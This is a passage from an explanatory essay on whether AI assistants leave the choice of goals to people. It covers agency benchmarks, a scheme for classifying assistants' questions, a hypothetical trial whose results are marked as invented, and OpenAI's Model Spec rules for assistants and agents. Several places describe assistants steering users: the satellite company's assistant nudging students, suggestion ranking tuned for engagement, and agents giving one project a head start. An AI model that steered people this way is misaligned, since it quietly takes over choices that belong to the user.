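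People disagree about what supports agency. When 468 people rated a sample of the replies, the average agreement between one person and the rest was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The o3 model agreed more closely with the average human rating, at 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage treating the benchmark as a leaderboard or a score to maximise.

Later benchmarks use longer conversations. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) combined measures from 26 benchmarks, including HumanAgencyBench, and tested ten models from 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to six turns, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the assistant had shown a particular good or bad behaviour. In the area of agency and purpose, the models showed the good behaviour in 56.0% of tests and avoided the bad behaviour in 43.9%, compared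 with averages of 68.7% and 53.1% across all areas.

In one test, a simulated user was choosing between a secure but stagnant job and an offer in another city. GPT-5.6 Terra first helped the user compare the two options. When the user became frustrated and demanded a definite answer, the model replied "Turn down this offer", then backed down when the user challenged it. A judge who saw only the last message would have missed the failure.

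This may not have been a failure. The user had asked for a verdict and could ignore it, so on the answerability account the decision might still be theirs. The simulated users also had instructions to provoke bad behaviour, and reviewers thought that 71% of sampled conversations involved significant or extreme pressure on the assistant. The pass rates therefore measure how models behave under pressure, not how often ordinary users encounter these problems.

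*SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) comes closer to the case of hidden steering. It tests whether a personal agent serves its user when it has to work through a platform whose aims differ from the user's. Across 17 models, the agents had more trouble with the platform's requests for data and the user's rules about consent than with the platform's ranking of options. All the users were artificial, so the result shows how rankings affect agents, not how they affect people.

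### Classifying an assistant's questions

An assistant can influence a goal by asking about it, as well as by suggesting one. Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, published a scheme for sorting the questions that assistants ask. It has three main groups, shown here with invented examples:

- Curiosity-oriented questions open up a subject or the user's reasoning. The six types ask about missing knowledge, causes, further possibilities, the user's own assumptions, other people's viewpoints, and what would happen if something changed. An example is "Who suffers most when a city gets hot?"
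- Questions that manage the task ask for context, clear up an ambiguity, settle a format or keep the conversation going, such as "Would you like a table?"
- Problematic questions probe for private information or steer the user towards an answer, such as "Isn't shade clearly the best topic?"

Borah and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to apply the scheme to four public collections of conversations. Curiosity-oriented questions made up 17% to 28% of the total, and questions about the user's own assumptions were especially rare. Most of the models in the collections were old, and people had written the assistant's side of one collection, so newer assistants may ask different questions.

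Human checkers agreed with GPT-5-mini 92% of the time about whether a question was curiosity-oriented. Many of the disagreements were over sensitive, leading or confusing questions, so the labels may be least reliable for studying steering, which is where researchers would need them most.

Even perfect labels would miss some steering. The satellite company's assistant steered students by asking all of them which images looked most interesting and never asking about tenants, but the question sounds open on its own. To detect this kind of steering, researchers would have to compare the topics of an assistant's questions across many users with different interests.

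Users often showed more curiosity in their next message after the assistant asked a curiosity-oriented question, but users who were already curious may have prompted the assistant to ask it. In an analysis of longer exchanges, users showed slightly less curiosity over the first three replies after such a question than after other questions. In a separate study, 50 people compared possible replies to the same messages. They usually preferred a direct answer, but more often chose the curiosity-oriented question as the reply that would make them keep thinking.

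### How far scores predict effects on people

None of these benchmarks shows that people who use a high-scoring assistant end up with goals that are more their own. They score what an assistant writes, usually to an artificial user. *Althea* cites an analysis of 250,000 Claude conversations. The assistant actively taught in two-thirds of them, but that figure doesn't show whether anyone learned. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say they cannot know the long-term consequences of the behaviours they measured.

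The scores are still useful for finding behaviours to test. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest randomised trials of particular behaviours. Researchers could build two versions of one assistant that differ only in whether they leave important decisions to the user, then randomly assign people to one or the other. If both groups considered their decisions equally well, a high score for deferring would be a poor guide to how the assistant affects people. Researchers would learn more from one such comparison than from ranking ten companies' models, which differ in many ways at once.

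### A trial that could settle more

Suppose 600 new master's students each have to choose a project for the coming year. A trial could follow them from their first ideas to the work they do:

1. Before using an assistant, each student privately lists the problems they are considering and what would count as solving each one.
2. The researchers randomly place 200 students in each of three groups. One has no assistant, one has an assistant that only asks questions, and one has the same assistant with permission to suggest problems.
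3. After a week, the students write new lists and choose a project. From then on, everyone gets the same AI help with the work.
4. A month later, experts who do not know the groups interview the students without AI and score how well they defend their choices.
5. After the interview, a random half of each group sees a replay of how their choice developed, and says whether they accept it.
6. Nine months after the choice, the researchers record which projects the students are still working on.

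Comparing the first and second lists would show which problems appeared, disappeared or were reframed. Uptake is harder to measure because students who take a suggestion might have had the same idea anyway. The assistant could write suggestions for all 600 students, based on a short description of each student's interests, but show them only to the suggestions group. Matches in the other groups would show how often students reach the same projects without seeing the suggestions.

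The results below are invented.

| Measure | No assistant | Questions only | Suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt control, out of 7 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Chose a project on the assistant's list | 10% | 12% | 40% |
| Chance that two random students chose the same problem | 2% | 2% | 9% |
| Defence without AI, out of 10 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Accept how they came to the project, after the replay | 95% | 94% | 80% |
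| Still working on it after nine months | 50% | 60% | 65% |

In the suggestions group, 80 students chose a project on the list, but about 20 would probably have done so without seeing it. The suggestions therefore account for about 60 choices, an effect that does not show up in the ratings of felt control. A student in that group would also share a problem with about 18 of the other 199 students, compared with about 4 for a student in each of the other groups.

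Which group has the most authorship depends on the measure. The suggestions group does worst on origination, and a fifth of its students who saw the replay object to how they came to their projects. Yet its students are the most likely to keep working on what they chose, which is some evidence of endorsement. The questions-only group gives the best defences. Averaging these results into one authorship score would hide these differences, and the weights would depend on which philosophical account the researchers preferred.

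Working on a project for nine months is also an imperfect sign that a student endorses it. Some students may continue because it is too late to switch, while others may drop a project because early results ruled it out. The researchers would need to ask students why they stayed or left.

Comparisons within a group would be less trustworthy. Suppose students who took a suggestion scored 5.5 for their defence, while the rest of the suggestions group scored 7.2. Taking a suggestion might have weakened their grasp of the project, or students who knew less about the field might have been more likely to take one.

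The trial might also need more students. With 200 in each group, a gap between 50% and 60% still at work after nine months would be barely statistically significant, and it would not be significant if a quarter of the students stopped answering. Students might use a chatbot at home or discuss suggestions with friends in another group, which would make the groups look more alike. Assigning whole departments instead of individuals would reduce the sharing but require a larger trial.

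The students' answers show whether they accept the history of their goals. Because only half of each group sees the replay, comparing the halves eight months later shows whether learning that history makes people give the goals up.

To help detect steering, the researchers could also give half of the suggestions group lists that lean towards satellite data and the other half lists that lean towards fieldwork, with projects that experts consider equally good. They would have to tell students in advance that lists might lean one way, and let them switch projects after learning which way theirs did. If students' choices tended to match the lean of their lists, the assistant would be influencing what they worked on, even if both halves felt equally in control, defended their projects equally well and worked on them for just as long.

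## Design choices and rules that leave the choice of goals to people

Designers can change when an assistant's suggestions appear, what it asks and what it remembers. AI companies can write rules for their models, and universities and funders can write rules for researchers. Few studies have directly tested how any of these measures affects the goals people choose, so the evidence for most of them comes from experiments on related questions.

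### In the editor

Inline suggestions help writers finish a thought faster, but they also introduce ideas the writer did not have. Bhat and colleagues recommend that designers handle these two functions separately. Completions would appear at the cursor only when the writer's direction is clear. Ideas that might change the topic or framing would appear less often and off to the side, where the writer can consider them deliberately. A single polished sentence can feel like the default, so the editor would also offer several alternatives and show how each would change the surrounding text.

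Bhat and colleagues based this advice on their interviews and logs and did not test it. Following it would probably slow writers only a little. In their data, the median writer with an assistant took 28 of 112 words from it and finished in 213 seconds, compared with 237 seconds for the median writer without one, so withholding every suggestion might have added about 24 seconds to a typical writer's time. The effect on quality could matter more, since they also cite research in which fuller suggestions improved people's writing, though they sometimes left people less satisfied with the process.

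Software cannot easily detect when a writer has settled on a direction. The assistant in the experiment waited for a pause in typing, but people often pause because they are still thinking. An outline or a finished opening sentence would be a better signal. Shorter suggestions might also help, because three words can finish a sentence but can hardly change its topic. Before large language models, autocomplete systems typically offered one to three words, and designers avoided longer suggestions because they took time to read.

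Withholding suggestions is hardest on people who have nothing in mind yet, such as the users with repetitive social media feeds who didn't open an available chat panel. A text editor could show a small button that offers ideas, but hide the ideas until the writer clicks it.

Offering several options helps only if they differ. Ideas from a single model tend to resemble one another, and a choice of three AI drafts did not clearly increase how much people felt their postcards were their own. An assistant could show how the options differ by stating what would count as solving each problem. For the geography student, one project might lead to a planting plan, another to a rule for landlords and a third to better heat warnings. This would take longer to read, which is reasonable for someone choosing a project but not for someone finishing an email.

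### In the conversation

The assistant listed eight projects, none of which involved the tenants. If it had asked the student beforehand what first interested her about heat, she might have mentioned them. Asking about aims first may also improve the options. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people who start from their objectives find more varied and effective options for important decisions.

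Developers can train assistants to ask clarifying questions. If training rewards each reply separately, an immediate answer can score well even when the request is vague. Molinaro and colleagues describe CollabLLM, a method that simulates the rest of the conversation and bases part of a reply's reward on how that conversation turns out. A clarifying question can then earn a high reward, and models trained this way performed better on their tasks.

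People can't always say what they want. In a 2008 study by Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney, people often left out objectives that they later recognised as important. An assistant that only asks people for their objectives would miss these. It seems better to ask first and then suggest objectives the person may have missed.

An assistant cannot list every project it left out, but it could also state the choice behind its list, for example: "These all treat heat as a matter of land cover. I could also look at housing, health or working conditions." Such a note would at least be more specific than the general warnings about biased autocomplete, which failed. But a model may not recognise its own omissions, and the note would leave things out too. Researchers could test such notes by checking whether people who see them come up with problems that appear in neither the answer nor the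 note.

Developers can easily remove some invitations to continue a conversation. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…" and "If you want…". The notes contain no figures on whether people then asked different questions. Some users will also miss out on useful offers, since "If you want" can introduce either a good next step or a distraction.

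These measures help individuals but could still lead them all to the same project. An assistant could vary what it suggests to different users by reordering its ideas, drawing on different papers or using what it knows about each person. Heidari and Mohseni suggest that more capable systems might deliberately vary their assumptions and methods.

Variety leaves some individuals with worse projects. Suppose an assistant has ten unrelated heat projects, with chances of an important result falling one point at a time from 15% to 6%. If ten students all do the best project in the same way, the field has a 15% chance of a result. If each student takes a different project, the chance of at least one result rises to about 67%, but the average student's chance falls to 10.5%. A student who asked for the best project and received the tenth best would have good reason to complain. It would be more honest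 to show everyone the whole list in random order, or to say roughly how many other people have received each idea.

### A record of goals that the user can correct

Most assistants work from the latest request and whatever they have kept from earlier conversations. In November 2026, Molinaro and colleagues at Microsoft proposed that an assistant should also keep an explicit record of what the person is trying to achieve. The record would contain answers to seven questions about each goal, link the goal to the larger goals it serves and the smaller steps towards it, and show where each entry came from. The student's record might look like this.

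| Question | Entry | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| What? | Find out why some homes stay hot at night | She wrote it |
| Who? | The student | She wrote it |
| Who else? | Her supervisor and a tenants' association | She wrote it |
| When? | Choose a project by Friday | She wrote it |
| Where? | Satellite images and census files | The assistant inferred it from files she opened |
| Why? | Help people who cannot afford to cool a bedroom | She wrote it |
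| How? | Map changes in shade | The assistant suggested it, and she has not accepted it |

Readers of this table can see that the proposed method may not serve the purpose, whereas in a chat, several pages of satellite code can obscure the mismatch. The record would also keep a history of changes, so researchers could see when the assistant's proposals began to replace the student's own. Molinaro and colleagues want people to be able to inspect and correct the assumptions an assistant makes about their goals, especially when different interpretations would lead to very different commitments.

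They favour a mixed approach, in which the assistant proposes possible goals and the person revises and endorses them, partly because people in an experiment by Chi and colleagues acted less often on goals an AI had written for them. But they argue for a design and do not test a working system, so it is not known whether people would read or correct such a record.

The greatest danger is probably that the record keeps old goals in place. An assistant infers goals mostly from past documents and meetings, but a goal concerns what someone wants to do next. If the student has spent a week on satellite images because the assistant made them easy to use, it might conclude that she wants to study satellite images and offer her more of them. Her work the following week would then seem to confirm that conclusion. In Yang's experiments, some assistants kept applying decisions that people had since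 reversed, which suggests how much a mistaken picture of the user could affect the help an assistant gives.

A visible record could reduce this problem, because people can correct an entry they can see. But an entry in a tidy table may look more settled than a remark in a chat. Molinaro and colleagues insist that an inferred goal should not automatically have the same status as one the person has endorsed. They also want research goals to stay deliberately provisional. An assistant could do both by removing inferred goals after a set time unless the person confirms them. If they stayed until someone deleted them, people would tend to keep the assistant's inferences by default.

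Keeping the record up to date takes effort, and constant requests for confirmation would annoy people into agreeing. Molinaro and colleagues cite research in which monitoring progress made people more likely to reach their goals, but monitoring helps only if the goals are still worth reaching. They point out that discovering a more important goal can be a good outcome even if the person completes fewer of the original ones.

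An employer might also want to read the record, and a manager could use it to see who doubts a project or to decide what employees should want. Molinaro and colleagues therefore call for limits on which people and systems can see each goal. Without such limits, people would have good reason to write down only goals that please their managers, and the assistant would then help them with those.

### What AI companies ask of their models

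AI companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override root rules, which come from the document itself. Below them are OpenAI's system rules, then instructions from developers (the companies that build products on its models), then instructions from users. Guidelines come last, and the context of a conversation can be enough to override them.

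Several rules in the October 2025 version bear on the choice of goals:

- OpenAI will not allow anyone to use its models for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy".
- A model may think about a user's long-term goals, but it may not start pursuing goals that the instructions neither state nor imply. If someone describes trouble with a colleague, it can offer advice but not message the colleague.
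- A model may not pursue revenue for OpenAI. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the model should explain that the free plan may be enough.
- A model may politely push back when a request seems to be against the user's interests, but it should respect the user's final decision.
- If a user's later instruction contradicts an earlier one, the later one counts. By this rule, Yang's investors should have received the cancellation letter they requested.

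When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it wrote that its models should help users "make their own best decisions" and avoid "steering users with an agenda". The word "agenda" suggests a purpose, but an assistant that proposes satellite projects to everyone out of habit could influence a field as much without one.

Another rule might even encourage such a habit. When a request is ambiguous, OpenAI wants models to assume that the user has goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being". This spares people many trivial questions, and an explicit instruction overrides the assumption. But a student with a vague interest and an unusual reason for it may get the answer that suits the average student.

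The ban on unstated goals also limits how an assistant can promote variety in the projects people choose. If it secretly gave each student a different project for the good of science, it would be pursuing a goal that none of them had set. OpenAI specifically rules out actions that try to benefit humanity directly unless the instructions call for them. A university could stay within these rules by telling its own assistant to vary ideas and letting students know that it does.

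The revenue rule covers OpenAI and other providers of language models, but developers have much more freedom. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells its assistant to steer customers towards its own products and not to mention other shops unless asked. A model that follows these instructions is within the rules. The shop's customers probably expect this, but someone using a general research tool would not. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not see a developer's instructions and may have different goals from the developer. A satellite company's secret payment could fall under the ban on manipulation, but the shop example shows that the rules don't forbid steering in itself.

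Coverage has other limits too. OpenAI promises to be transparent with users of its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, about the important rules behind its models' behaviour, but only encourages other developers to do the same. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) applies to "mainline, general-access Claude models", and some of the company's specialised models do not fully fit it. People who use a specialised research tool would need to know which model it runs on and what instructions the developer has added.

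### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI says that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how closely the models follow it. Their test has 596 short conversations covering 225 specific requirements. GPT-5 Thinking gave each reply five scores from 1 to 7, and a reply counted as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7.

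| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models clearly do better than GPT-4o, though partly because OpenAI has changed the rules since it trained the older models. The two-point gap between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the replies, including its own, and received the highest score. A grader from another company would make the result more convincing, though the score doesn't prove favouritism. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test does not weight situations by how important or common they are.

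The overall scores are weak evidence about steering. There are fewer than three conversations for each requirement, and most cover simple, everyday situations with no attempt to trick the model. The test also leaves out agents, which OpenAI assesses internally. Even a much larger set of single conversations could miss an assistant that gives a thousand students the same good advice, because each reply would comply with the requirements. To catch this, evaluators would need to compare replies across users with different aims. A good average score can also hide the relevant fault. Anthropic's models had a good average on HumanAgencyBench but were weak at respecting unusual values.

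Rules for a model may not cover everything in the product. Separate systems often choose which suggested questions to show based on how likely people are to click on them. Even if a language model wrote every question honestly and without regard to revenue, the company could still show only the ones that keep people talking. To detect this, an auditor would need to examine what the company rewards across the whole product, as well as the model's replies.

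### Agents that start work unasked

Unlike an assistant that only proposes a project, an agent may start work before the person has decided to pursue it. Since September 2025, OpenAI has wanted agents to work like consultants under contract, within limits that both the agent and the user understand. These agreed limits should specify which smaller goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must stop and ask.

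In OpenAI's example, a user tells the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London. Before booking, the assistant lists the dates, the hotel area, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour time limit, and asks whether these are right. Every agreed scope of work must have a time limit, and any other agents the assistant uses must keep to the same terms. The assistant must ask for a wider scope before going beyond those terms, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest.

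These rules work better for a trip than for choosing a project. Suppose the student lets an agent read new papers overnight and try out promising analyses, with a limit of $20. By morning it has a working map of shade but nothing on tenants, because it could not visit any. It has stayed within its budget, sent no emails and deleted nothing, but it has made the shade project easier to pursue than the tenant project before she has chosen between them. OpenAI's examples of side effects include spending money, sending messages and changing files, which are all easier to notice than a head start on one project.

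A scope for exploratory work could address this by letting the agent spend an hour on each of three projects but not continue with any until the student chooses. For the tenants' project, the agent could use the hour to draft a letter to a tenants' association or find out what permission the sensors would need. The overnight work would be less impressive and some of it would be wasted, but the student would have a fairer choice in the morning.

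An agent's report should briefly state which options it considered and abandoned, and why, because a list of finished work hides those options from the user. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking can show a plan at the start, and users can change its course while it works, though this helps only those who are watching.

A few requests for approval that state clearly what has changed would probably protect people better than routine requests at every step. OpenAI warns that if an agent keeps asking about trivial actions, people may get used to agreeing automatically. Approval also protects people only if they understand what they are approving, as Yang's experiment with the switched letter showed.

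Commercial interests are harder to see when an agent acts as well as talks. A shop's agent that recommends the shop's products leaves the decision to the customer, but a general agent with permission to buy things may determine the purchase by choosing which sellers to look at, and the user may never see the others. The agreed scope could require the agent to disclose any payment that affects its choices and to show at least one alternative from a seller that has not paid.

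### Choosing research questions

Researchers' institutions can also make rules, but many rules about using AI are impossible to enforce. Nobody can see whether a scientist had an idea before opening an assistant, or whether the scientist made a real choice in picking the question an AI had ranked first. Heidari and Mohseni think that rules against using a better tool in private, where nobody can check, will probably remain aspirations. Such rules would also put honest researchers at a disadvantage.

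They therefore prefer requirements that other people can check, such as their rule that a named researcher must take responsibility for each question, give reasons for it and be free to reject the AI's proposals. Colleagues can test those reasons in existing settings, such as doctoral examinations, job talks, grant panels and replies to reviewers. Researchers may have used AI for the work, but in these settings they should be able to answer for it without AI.

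Heidari and Mohseni make a similar proposal for the literature behind a question. Researchers would mark each reference in a paper as "core" if they know and understand the work, or "skimmed" if they only consulted it, perhaps with an AI's help. An examiner could then ask about any core reference. The labels would show how much of the literature behind a question the researchers know at first hand, though not which papers an assistant had left out.

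Heidari and Mohseni reserve rules about process for settings where other people can see the process, especially training. They want early-career researchers to practise choosing questions without AI until they can do it and judge the results independently. A supervisor could ask the geography student for a page of possible questions before she used an assistant. Working without AI would mostly disadvantage students whose supervisors have little time for them, since an assistant may be their only adviser. Heidari and Mohseni describe their recommendations as defaults that each field should adapt, so a department could shorten the period without AI for students who would otherwise have no help.

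A rule that colleagues can check may still fail to protect variety, which is part of its purpose. The student could learn to defend the shade project very well without ever having considered another. If all her classmates did the same, each project would have a responsible person and good reasons behind it, but the field would be no more varied. Heidari and Mohseni also worry about narrowing, but they treat it as a reason for caution with today's tools and base their recommendation on people's authority to choose. Funders would need a separate measure of variety, such as comparing the questions across all the applications they receive.

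The power to reject an AI's proposal is also harder to check than the reasons. A researcher may formally have this power but lose a month of computing time by using it. An institution could check whether people who turned down a proposal received comparable support for the question they preferred. If nobody has ever turned one down, either the proposals are extremely good or people are not using the power.

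Human control also has drawbacks because people can be biased, slow or captured by narrow interests, as Heidari and Mohseni accept. They would reserve full public deliberation for important decisions, such as research priorities, and let people delegate many routine choices as long as they set the standards. They also acknowledge that AI companies, which now shape science too, are not bound by a research community's norms in the way its members are.

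### When to propose and when to hold back

An assistant that never proposed anything would avoid influencing people, but only by withholding information. The student might spend three years measuring bedrooms without learning that another city had already published the same data. People also forget objectives that matter to them, and a suggestion can remind them. An early suggestion can improve decisions too, as it did for the physicians who read the AI's analysis before answering.

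An assistant can also question people's aims too much. Someone who has decided to study shade and wants help with the code does not need to justify that decision again. OpenAI gives avoiding paternalism as a reason for letting users override as many of its instructions as possible. Even a gentle question can influence what people decide. Fewer of Yang's investors went through with cancelling when the assistant first asked whether they wanted its view.

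The stakes are a reasonable guide to whether an assistant should interrupt with a question. Suppose a one-minute question has a 1% chance of moving the student to a project that is 10% more valuable. The expected gain is 0.1% of the value of her work, which is equivalent to five hours over a three-year project of about 5,000 working hours. For an email that takes ten minutes, the same calculation gives 0.6 seconds. These figures are invented, and a question can also move someone to a worse project, but a large difference in stakes can justify the same assistant asking in one case and not in the other.

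Before the student chooses a project, the assistant could ask what interests her, offer different kinds of options and say what they leave out. Once she has chosen, it should help with the project and raise the choice again only if something important changes, for example if the satellite images turn out to be unreliable. She could also tell the assistant whether she wants ideas, criticism or only help with the code.

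Letting users decide how much the assistant proposes seems the most respectful option, but it relies on them knowing what they need. People with little confidence in themselves, who lost the most ownership in the experiment by Chi and colleagues, might be the most likely to ask for a finished goal. Refusing them would be paternalistic, but the assistant could offer several draft goals instead of one and ask them to write their own reason for each before choosing.
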